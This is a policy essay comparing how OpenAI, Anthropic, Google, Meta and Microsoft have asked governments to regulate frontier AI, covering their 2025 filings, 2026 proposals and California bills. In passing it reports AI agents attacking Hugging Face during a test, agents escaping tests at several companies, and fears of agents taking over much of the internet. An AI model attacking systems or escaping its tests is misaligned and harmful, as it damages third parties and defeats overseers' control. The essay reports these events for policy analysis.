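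Altman has been more consistent in calling for an international AI body. In 2023 he proposed one like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In July 2026 he argued in the Financial Times that governments should set the rules for AI, and proposed a US-led forum that would establish safety standards and give "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", as quoted by Fast Company Middle East. The forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that followed its rules. Axios describes access to frontier models and markets as the forum's leverage.

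Losing that access could hurt a company more than a fine. But the penalty would apply only to those who stayed outside the system or broke its rules, while a licensing agency decides whether each developer may build. The forum comes closer than the June blueprint to the goal of binding everyone, because it would reach foreign developers that Congress can't easily regulate.

Altman's record is hard to explain by fear of the technology alone. OpenAI reported in the blueprint that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and listed cyberattacks and biological misuse among growing concerns. Someone moved only by those dangers should have wanted more control in 2026 than in 2023, but he wanted less. Competitive advantage explains his record somewhat better. A licence is worth most to the leading company, and OpenAI led in 2023, whereas by September 2026 Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the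 Frontier?*, judged that Anthropic was winning the race. Politics may best explain the timing. His 2025 answer replied to a leading question from a powerful senator, under an administration that had revoked its predecessor's AI order.

OpenAI's position on state AI laws has changed less than it appears. The company supported the failed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules in 2025, according to Fast Company Middle East. In its 2026 blueprint, it praised the states as laboratories and said Congress should copy their frontier laws, then override state laws on the same risks. It calls this strategy "reverse federalism". Both proposals would take control of frontier safety from the states, but the second would replace their laws with federal duties.

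Altman has also discussed giving the US government a stake in OpenAI. That stake would give the government a financial reason not to restrict OpenAI's products, which is hard to reconcile with his call for impartial standards.

### The 2026 positions compared

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for federal power to block releases. Google published a plan for a new regulatory body the same month, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his own version in July. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also complained in July about the lack of clear rules. In a single week that month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an open letter and a Wall Street Journal op-ed and gave an interview to the New York Times, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz* (2026). He published a much longer essay on 10 August. Amodei wrote two more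 essays, in September and November, on slowing AI development.

| Leader and company | Who tests | Who can block a release | What is mandatory | What happens to state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | A federal agency, or private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects | The government, on four named risks | Outside testing above a compute threshold, security for model weights, prompt incident reports | Federal law sets a minimum, and states may go further in most areas |
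| Altman, OpenAI | CAISI, plus independent assessors it certifies | No one in government; the developer decides | CAISI evaluation of the most capable models, published safety plans, yearly audits, incident reports | Congress overrides state laws on the same frontier risks |
| Hassabis, Google | Developers at first, with auditors checking their procedures; later, auditors checking the models too | No one at first; Hassabis's reviews could later become a condition of sale | Membership of the new body and a statement of compliance before a major release; audits start as voluntary | Washington leads on national security; no explicit position on preemption |
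| Zuckerberg, Meta | The developer, while the government reviews partly trained models | Meta's own independent directors | No new legal duty | No position in the August essay |
| Smith, Microsoft | A new regulator, under Microsoft's 2023 blueprint | The regulator, by refusing a licence, under the same blueprint | Licences for powerful models, under the same blueprint | No position in his July remarks |

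Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the same five companies in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* and judged that their most consequential disagreement was whether to slow or stop frontier development. On the closely related question of whether CAISI should be able to halt model releases, their chart wrongly shows OpenAI as leaving the matter open. OpenAI's June blueprint explicitly rules it out. They worked from two other OpenAI documents, which probably explains the error.

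The chart's other errors are smaller. It lists Google's proposed body as the "Federal AI Regulation Organization", but Google's name for it is "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. It also lists Meta as rejecting "the premise of pre-release review". Zuckerberg rejects a fixed review with a set timeline, but he wants officials to examine models during training and accepts that extra time for safety may sometimes be worth taking. Microsoft's entry is based mainly on a 2023 blueprint that predates all the events that prompted the other plans.

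Press accounts in July made the leaders' positions sound more alike than they were. Axios reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all proposed bodies able to limit access to models judged too dangerous. Altman's international forum may fit that description, but the domestic regulator his company had asked for a few weeks earlier does not.

Praise from rivals is also a poor guide to which rules they want. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Altman called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful", Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent", and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point". The plan starts with voluntary reviews and leaves its hardest choices for later, so none of them had much to object to.

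### Amodei's case for going beyond disclosure

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic asked mainly for transparency laws until 2026. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company thought AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape control, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, so that legislators could later write precise rules based on that evidence.

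He argues that the evidence now exists. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities, he writes, had the potential to disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they fly. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release that poses unacceptable risks, but only if those risks involve cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic published draft legislation alongside the essay.

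His account of the company's past simplifies the record. In July 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, and he used the same comparison with cars and airplanes. In January 2026 he was still calling transparency legislation "the right place to start" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He therefore went from supporting mandatory tests to supporting disclosure and back to tests, now with an explicit power to block models.

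Amodei offers another reason that explains this path better. He writes that transparency laws and similar measures "have felt like all that was possible" while most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology. So, like Altman, he adjusted his requests to what politicians might accept. But when Washington became more open to regulation in 2026, Amodei asked for more than he had in 2023, while Altman asked for less.

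In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI. The other is an incident in which a group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of the agents' abilities. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

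His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have, so that they can check its safety practices and training methods.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

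Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, without waiting for its competitors, and asked governments to require the same of them.

This looks like a reversal, because Amodei saw no point in a pause when campaigners called for one in 2023. He says his test has always been what developers would do with the extra time. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones, while today's models offer plenty to study. He could have made up this test afterwards, but it rests on a specific claim about research that other researchers can dispute. In November he still thought stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

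In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic's earlier framework would have accepted preemption of state law by a federal law at least as strict as its own proposal. But in November passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and says that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

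These two positions are the strongest evidence in his essays against a purely commercial motive. A company that wanted legal certainty would ask for a single national rule and a safe harbour, and he gives up both. But neither concession has hurt Anthropic yet, because Congress has passed nothing.

His critics point to timing and market position. The Decoder notes that the June essay came out the same week as Claude Fable 5, soon after Anthropic filed a draft for its share offering. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks why the head of the leading company should decide how fast everyone goes.

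Pacing would help a leading company if its lead is shrinking and hurt it if its lead is growing. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead on some measure of capability, and the law limits every company to 12 points of improvement a year. If the leader would otherwise improve by 20 points a year and its rival by 12, the limit keeps the lead at 10 points after a year instead of letting it grow to 18. If the rival would otherwise improve by 20 points and the leader by 12, the limit keeps the lead at 10 instead of letting it shrink to 2.

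If the company with the best AI can use it to build the next one fastest, Amodei's argument implies the first case, at least for now. But a company that feared a rival was about to make a breakthrough would also want a limit. He writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so he isn't asking Anthropic to give up its lead.

Mowshowitz supports stricter rules but also doubts him. He thinks Anthropic only sometimes accepts short-term losses for safety, and that by competing at the frontier it pushes other companies to go faster.

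### Meta's argument about a month's delay

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that the main danger from very capable AI is that a few companies, governments or machines will control it. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about computer security, where defenders with good AI would find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers could use them.

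The argument is weaker where attack is much easier than defence. A defender can patch software in hours, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Zuckerberg partly concedes this for biological weapons, where he asks for humility, favours controls on physical materials, and says his strategy should change if harmful examples appear. Amodei wants testing before release because he doesn't want to wait for those examples.

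He objects to a review before release because he thinks any policy that slows American releases, "even by a month", could put US leadership at risk. In his view, companies copy each other's advances within months, and even a two-month lead is extremely valuable. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, contrasts his plan with federal screening of frontier models for up to a month.

The effect of a one-month review depends on whether the developer keeps working during it. Suppose a US company finishes a model every four months, and a foreign company matches each one six months later. If the US company trains its next model during the review, every release comes a month late, and its public lead falls from six months to five and stays there. If it has to stop work until the review ends, it loses another month with each new model, and the lead is gone after six models.

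Zuckerberg's warning would therefore be right about a rule that halted training, but it is much weaker against one that only delayed release. It is weaker still if foreign companies improve by copying American models after their release, because a delay then holds up the copies too. But if the lead is only two months, as he fears it may be, a one-month delay equals half of it.

Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree most about China, though both want to keep limits on chip exports to slow it down. Amodei thinks these limits, and the advantage the US already has, leave time for precautions. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, he also wants a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and an agreement with China on testing, dangerous uses and the speed of self-improvement. Zuckerberg defends distillation, arguing that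 people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. This helps open models, but it also helps foreign rivals catch up, which worries him.

Zuckerberg proposes that companies share models with the government during training and lend it engineers, so that officials can repair critical systems before the public gets access. The government would see the models early but would have no power to stop anything. He doesn't say what should happen if officials find something alarming, beyond general remarks about coordinating and adjusting. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta also gave its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria and check releases against them. That limits Zuckerberg more than before, but it is still a voluntary commitment.

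Zuckerberg supported open models before his 2026 essays, though Meta has acted on that support unevenly. According to Time, he argued in 2024 that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. An expert at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risk, objected that authoritarian governments are large institutions too. In 2025 he warned of "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*. By August 2026 Meta was announcing new open models again, and he described companies that keep powerful models to themselves as the most dangerous possibility.

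Griffin and Wagner (2026) report in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that Meta's earlier Llama models had disappointed the industry and that the company had since moved away from its old approach. Meta's openness has therefore varied with its commercial plans, though its argument for openness has stayed much the same. Platformer criticizes Zuckerberg more broadly for treating AI safety as a question of who holds power, even though developers may be unable to control the systems at all. Amodei saw the Hugging Face attack as an early version of a catastrophe, while Zuckerberg cited it because the victims had used open models to repair their systems.

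### Google's proposed regulator and Microsoft's complaint

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes the FARO, a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Google prefers this to a federal licensing agency or reliance on each company's own directors. The closest model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The FARO's board would include independent directors and industry representatives. Google argues mainly that a private body could hire experts at market salaries and keep up with the technology better than an ordinary agency.

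A frontier model developer would join the FARO. Before releasing a significantly new model, the developer would state that it had followed its own published safety plan. Auditors would check each year whether the company had kept to the plan and, once the FARO had agreed on technical standards, whether its models met them. Companies could fix problems before an audit report became final, and the reports would stay confidential. OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, would make developers publish what CAISI found.

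Google's documents differ on how binding the FARO's oversight would be. The white paper compares the FARO to bodies that enforce compulsory rules on their members, but says only that companies "could" hire auditors in the early years. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary". Hassabis's plan would also begin with voluntary reviews. In all three versions, developers would agree to little at the start and leave the stricter stage to a body whose board includes them.

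Nothing here contradicts Google's earlier statements, partly because they contained little that was specific. Walker (2024), in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, wrote that AI was too important not to regulate and too important not to regulate well. The 2026 white paper repeats the line almost word for word. Google could use the line to support or oppose nearly any bill, so repeating it proves little. The FARO is better evidence because other people can judge its details.

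Google's plan would create a special regulator for rare national-security dangers and leave chatbots and other everyday products, many of which Google sells, mostly to existing law. Tech Policy Press criticizes the plan for steering legislators' attention toward the rare dangers, and Axios notes that critics fear regulatory capture. The proposal may still have political momentum. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in late July, suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA.

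Brad Smith's position is the easiest to link to a motive. At the AI for Good summit in July 2026, he said that the US had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and that businesses couldn't plan without rules. He wanted light regulation that was still firm enough to work. By then, the government had delayed or restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

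Smith's complaint matches the wish for legal certainty almost exactly. Microsoft sells other companies' models as well as its own, so an unexplained delay at OpenAI can disrupt Microsoft's products. The complaint is also consistent with Microsoft's 2023 blueprint, which proposed a licensing regulator, and Fast Company Middle East reports that the company still supports that plan. But Smith's July remarks were much vaguer than the blueprint, and someone who opposes licensing could agree with all of them.

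## What companies asked for in written submissions to governments

A US agency that proposes a rule must normally invite written public comments and consider them before finalizing it. Agencies also put out broader requests for information before they have a rule in mind. These submissions can be more specific than speeches because officials need wording and numbers they can use. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic (2025) asked the government to tighten limits on chip exports by lowering a specific threshold, which let buyers in most countries order almost 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review.

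Anthropic was responding to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which had asked in February for advice on an AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal research-coordination office that helped run the consultation, published 10,068 responses. Officials wanted a plan that would sustain American "AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements from hampering companies. Companies that asked for fewer requirements were telling officials what they hoped to hear, so requests for new ones are better evidence of what a company believed.

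### The March 2025 submissions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their filings. Microsoft at first published only a blog post on chip exports, although Axios saw a summary of the rest, and Meta gave its filing to the newsletter Platformer. The government released all the comments on 24 April, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. The entries for Microsoft and Meta below rest on press accounts, so a blank there is weaker evidence that the company made no request than a blank for the other three.

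| Company | Testing of models | State AI laws | Export controls | New federal legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary | Relief for companies that cooperate with federal testing | Keep the existing system but let more countries buy freely | A statute to override state laws, with no new duties |
| Anthropic | Compulsory if evidence shows critical national security risks | No request | Tighter, and covering more chips | No bill, but support for a future testing requirement |
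| Google | Voluntary, and done only by a developer's home government | Federal preemption for frontier models | "Balanced", with objections to the existing rule | A national framework for frontier models and a national approach to privacy |
| Microsoft | Support for NIST, the federal standards agency | No request reported | More countries able to buy freely, with stricter enforcement | Protections against AI fraud, and the CREATE AI Act on research computing |
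| Meta | No request reported | A warning that differing state rules raise costs | None on open models | An executive order, not a statute, declaring training on copyrighted data lawful |

Anthropic was the only company known to have raised compulsory testing. It asked the government to build the capacity to test models first and then decide from the evidence whether to require tests, but it proposed no deadline. Anthropic also supplied some of that evidence. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, and that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about turning biology into weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious.

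In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked for federal preemption of state laws affecting frontier models and for a "unified national framework" focused on national security. It did not say what the framework would require, and Transformer noted at the time, in *What AI companies want from Trump*, that much depends on those requirements. Google named no federal duty it would support, which suggests that it did not want such duties for their own sake.

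Google also objected to governments putting "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. The objection was about foreign governments, but it does not fit easily with Google's 2026 proposal for a regulatory body, the FARO. The filing is therefore better evidence than Google's published principles that the company changed its view.

The companies mostly agreed that the federal government should have a role in evaluating AI. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the US AI Safety Institute, which was then under threat of cuts, OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it, and Google wanted NIST to develop voluntary evaluations. Google's reason was partly commercial. It hoped that other countries would accept a test by the developer's home government, so that a company could "test once, run everywhere."

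### Relief from state laws in return for testing

OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies could choose to work with the Commerce Department, letting officials test their models on secure federal premises and learn about the risks. In return, the companies would get classified information about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the proposal to Axios as voluntary testing in exchange for protection from dozens of state laws.

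The offer was small, because OpenAI had already agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test its models without any relief from state laws in return. The proposal also set no consequences for alarming results in a federal test, so a company could have released the model anyway and would have kept its protection from state law.

OpenAI complained that states had introduced 781 AI-related bills that year, but it asked for protection only from rules on the security of frontier models, which few of those bills could have concerned. Its only example was California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. OpenAI was asking for protection from laws that might pass, as a company would if it wanted to head off regulation.

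OpenAI wanted a federal statute that would remove duties and add none. A footnote in its filing acknowledges that preempting state laws "will require an act of Congress". Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, was therefore nearly right to say that OpenAI no longer wanted a federal law, after loudly calling for AI legislation a year or two before.

Transformer hoped the filings would end the "always absurd" idea that companies had talked up the risks of AI to obtain a regulatory moat. The filings are evidence against that idea for 2025, because a company seeking a moat would want detailed, expensive rules, and OpenAI asked for no rules, relief for companies of every size, and a protected testing ground for start-ups. But they are weak evidence about 2023, when Altman proposed a licensing agency to a more receptive Congress. By March 2025 a licensing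 law was out of reach, so even a company that wanted one for selfish reasons would have stopped asking. An OpenAI employee defended the filing on similar grounds, saying the company was writing for its audience.

### Chip exports and what each company sold

Companies' commercial interests are easiest to see in their comments on the "diffusion rule", which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to stop advanced chips from reaching China through other countries. It sorted countries into three tiers. Fewer than twenty could buy the chips without limit, most faced caps, and China and a few others could not buy them at all.

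Google, which rents out computing power around the world, objected that the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. OpenAI wanted most countries moved into the top tier, which would have enlarged the market for American AI. Microsoft also wanted a larger top tier, and it asked for more resources to enforce a requirement that the most advanced chips go only to data centres the US government had certified. It argued that small data centre operators in Asia and the Middle East were renting such chips to Chinese companies without asking who the customers were. Stricter enforcement would have closed that gap and also hurt Microsoft's smaller competitors, which would find certification harder to get.

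Meta opposed any export controls on open-weight models, arguing that such controls would let Chinese developers set the world's standard. Meta did not mention that researchers had already used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military, as Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out.

Anthropic wanted the rule tightened. Besides the lower threshold for H100 orders, it asked for controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China within the existing limits. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before hosting large numbers of American chips. These requests were consistent with Anthropic's warnings about danger. They would also have done its business little harm, since it sold no chips and rented out no data centres, and they would have left its Chinese competitors with less computing power.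 They fit less well with the interests of its investors. Google, which reportedly owned 14 percent of Anthropic, disliked the rule.

### From voluntary testing to compulsory testing

The administration published its Action Plan in July 2025. Anthropic said many of the recommendations reflected its own submission, but its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* still called for strict export controls and standards for transparency in AI development. Its position on transparency had been milder in March, when it asked officials to find ways to "encourage" companies to share information about their testing and security.

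In September, OSTP (2025) asked which federal rules unnecessarily hindered AI, with answers due on 27 October. OpenAI's reply (2025) was mostly about electricity. It wanted the United States to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, up from 51 in 2024, and pointed out that China had added 429 that year. It also asked for wider tax credits for data centres and their suppliers, faster permits, and a national reserve of materials such as copper. OpenAI was then planning more than $400 billion of investment in American data centres over three years, so it stood to gain directly from most of these measures.

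The covering letter lists four main requests. Only the last concerns the security of frontier models, and none concerns state AI laws. The omission of state laws is weak evidence of a change of mind, because OSTP had asked about federal rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) raised state laws anyway, complaining of more than 1,100 bills introduced in the states that year and criticizing Colorado's broad AI law.

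By May 2026 the federal government had the voluntary testing that several companies had offered. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let federal experts evaluate their models before release. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements. But Congress had still not overridden any state AI law, so the companies had given the cooperation OpenAI proposed without getting the relief from state laws that it sought in return.

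OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint accepted compulsory evaluation and audits, whereas fifteen months earlier the company had offered something it was already doing. It still asked for preemption. California and New York had passed frontier laws in the meantime, which gave a company trying to limit state regulation reason to concede more. OpenAI's models had also become more capable, and its stated concern about growing dangers could also explain the change. The filings don't show how much each reason mattered.

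### OpenAI's paper to European officials

In September 2022, while European Union officials were negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI sent them a paper that, unlike the Action Plan filings, was not written for publication. Time obtained it from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests and reported on it in June 2023.

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Some legislators wanted to extend that category to general-purpose models. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. Another part of the Act already required companies to label such material, and OpenAI thought that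 was enough.

When Time published the paper, OpenAI's leaders were publicly asking for regulation. Altman had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate a month earlier. He had also said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrawn the remark within days.

OpenAI could honestly have supported the licences Altman proposed while seeking light treatment of GPT-3. The licences would have applied only above a certain level of capability, and few people thought GPT-3 dangerous enough to need one. OpenAI also said it had written the paper at policymakers' request. But the two positions were convenient for the company, which supported rules that would have applied mainly to future models and resisted rules on products it was already selling.

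European legislators dropped the idea of treating every general-purpose model as high-risk and wrote separate duties for the companies that make them. The change can't be attributed to OpenAI alone, because Google and Microsoft had also argued that the burden should fall on whoever puts a model to a risky use. Google repeated this argument to the White House in 2025, writing that developers should not bear responsibility for misuse by customers.

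### How much evidence companies supply

Companies know more about their models than officials do. Scholars have worried about information capture, in which companies use this advantage to steer regulators, for instance by overwhelming them with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in the evidence that commenters gave to US agencies.

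The researchers collected comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments, mainly by removing those shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. A language model then picked out the sources each comment cited. The researchers checked the results against documents they had labelled by hand, and the model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 means it missed nothing and invented nothing. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared commenters while holding comment length constant.

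Businesses cited sources less than every other kind of organization, but more than individuals did. At equal length, comments from trade associations had about 1.7 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from universities had 2.4 times as many, with government bodies and civil society groups in between. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

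Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. They use the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between an "honest broker", who widens the range of options for officials, and an "issue advocate", who narrows it. Civil society groups looked more like brokers and businesses more like advocates. They add that thinly sourced comments are inconsistent with companies' own calls for "evidence-based policymaking", and that in this setting such calls may be a way of delaying rules.

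The study measures how many sources commenters cite, which can mislead when companies hold evidence nobody else has. Anthropic's March 2025 filing looks thin and self-serving by the study's measures because five of its seven numbered notes cite Anthropic's own publications. But its most useful facts were the results of Anthropic's own tests on biological weapons, which no university could have supplied. Google's filing has more notes but cites only one academic article, a 2013 paper on mistaken patents, and contains no test results.

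The business category also covers far more than AI developers, so the averages may not describe the few companies that train frontier models. Commenters' citations of their own work varied more between organizations than between sectors. In that part of the analysis, 38 of the 779 commenters made 55 percent of these citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses and thirteen were civil society groups.

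### Safety arguments against oversight

A company can also use good safety work to make the case that no law is needed, as Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). Tran and colleagues summarize the argument as saying that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI firms. Yew and Judge apply it to several protective technologies. Training on synthetic data, for example, can protect people's privacy but also move a company's data handling outside the reach of privacy law. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities can inform regulators but also persuade them to rely on tests that the industry designs and controls.

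In 2025 filings, Google wrote that technical standards may often be better than legal definitions or thresholds because they keep up with the technology, and it wanted NIST's evaluations to be voluntary. OpenAI offered testing as a substitute for state law, in nearly those words.

Companies that ask for voluntary tests may not be trying to escape oversight, since voluntary tests often come before compulsory ones. Officials can't require a test that nobody has developed, and California's law grew out of companies' own safety frameworks. In the March 2025 filings, Anthropic gave the most detail about dangerous capabilities and was the only company to suggest that testing might become a legal duty. OpenAI and Meta, which wanted to avoid regulation, based their arguments on competition with China instead. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies mainly used safety arguments to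 escape oversight.

Platformer similarly reported that the word "safety" appeared once each in OpenAI's and Google's filings and never in Meta's. OpenAI in fact used the word at least three times, but only in the name of the government institute and in a passage about influencing standards abroad.

Yew and Judge could respond to Anthropic's example that a promise to accept compulsory tests once the evidence is strong enough requires nothing of a company until then, and that the company holds much of the evidence. Such a promise should be judged by what the company does when the evidence arrives. In June 2026, Anthropic called for mandatory testing and the power to block releases.

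### What a filing leaves out

A filing shows what a company is willing to ask for, but not how much it cares about each request. Google's twelve-page submission covered patents, immigration, cloud contracts and watermarks as well as state laws, but it does not show which requests Google's lobbyists pressed afterwards and which they dropped.

Filings also don't record conversations between companies and officials. In the week before the Action Plan deadline, Transformer noted a report that Zuckerberg had been at the White House again. The public can read what Meta wrote about open models but has no comparable account of that visit. It is hard to tell, too, whether a written request had any effect. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

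Companies can also leave their least popular requests to trade groups. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, told the White House that its members included many of the leading AI developers. According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), TechNet asked for a federal moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards were in place. OpenAI and Google made similar requests under their own names. Associations may also be better at making such requests, since in the study they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses.

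Anthropic's silence on state laws in March 2025 is therefore hard to interpret. The company may have been content with state regulation, thought it unwise to raise the subject with this administration, or been happy for others to raise it. Later state bills forced Anthropic and its competitors to be more explicit.

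## Which state bills each company backed or opposed

A company has less room for general statements about a state bill than in a White House consultation, because legislators vote on a fixed text and want to know who supports it. By July 2026 the states had enacted 150 of nearly 1,200 AI bills, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Only a handful of these deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models, and Anthropic and OpenAI took sides on nearly all of those.

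### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for dangerous abilities, hire outside auditors and be able to shut them down. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts the liability provisions among the bill's most controversial parts.

Google registered as opposed unless the legislature amended the bill. Meta registered "concerns" and argued against it, as did trade groups that represent the big developers.

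OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024, warning that the bill could damage American competitiveness and drive talent out of California. It said the federal government should handle regulation instead (The Digital Insider, *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation*). According to Longterm Wiki, Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any specific provision.

Wiener had a point, since no amendment could turn a state bill into a federal one. OpenAI also had little to offer in Washington at the time. Seven months later, it asked the White House for a federal law that would override state rules and add no duties. However, ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* reports that OpenAI backed another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required companies to label AI-generated content. OpenAI was already adding similar labels to its own images.

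Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047, although it would probably have covered his company, xAI. He had warned about AI for a decade and may have thought the bill was right. But he was also suing OpenAI, and xAI was behind its rivals, so a law that slowed the whole industry might have helped xAI catch up. His actions that year are consistent with both explanations.

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support California's SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It mainly asked that the state penalize developers after harm had occurred instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. The legislature made many of the changes. In August Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain and that parts of the bill still worried it.

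In its second letter, Anthropic stopped short of endorsing the bill, though supporters could quote the letter as an endorsement. The amendments Anthropic requested are more revealing. It asked California to give up most of its power to act before harm occurred, but in June 2026 Amodei asked the federal government to take the same kind of power.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) says he objected that the bill set strict standards by model size without enough regard to whether a model was used in high-risk settings. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from a trade group that represents Google and Meta, similarly says he vetoed the bill because it was too broad and not properly based on risk. Two years later, after AI agents had escaped from tests at several companies, Newsom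 ordered state agencies to write new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill.

### California's SB 53

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, required developers to publish safety plans and left out the liability provisions. Lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

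Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, while legislators could still reject it. The company said the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier companies were already doing, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar safety practices. It also said the law would hold every covered model to the same standard, and it approved of the exemptions for start-ups.

Anthropic's endorsement is close to what a company would say if it wanted rules that bind everyone. Anthropic was already paying for safety plans and wanted to keep its rivals from dropping theirs. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise concludes that much of the law makes existing practice mandatory and so puts competitors on an equal footing. The endorsement therefore committed Anthropic to very little that was new. It would have been better evidence of conviction if the bill had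 required something the company was not yet doing.

OpenAI took the opposite side in a letter to Newsom that August. It had just announced that it would sign the European Union's code of practice, which it said already contained requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California", as quoted by PYMNTS. It therefore proposed that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed the code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

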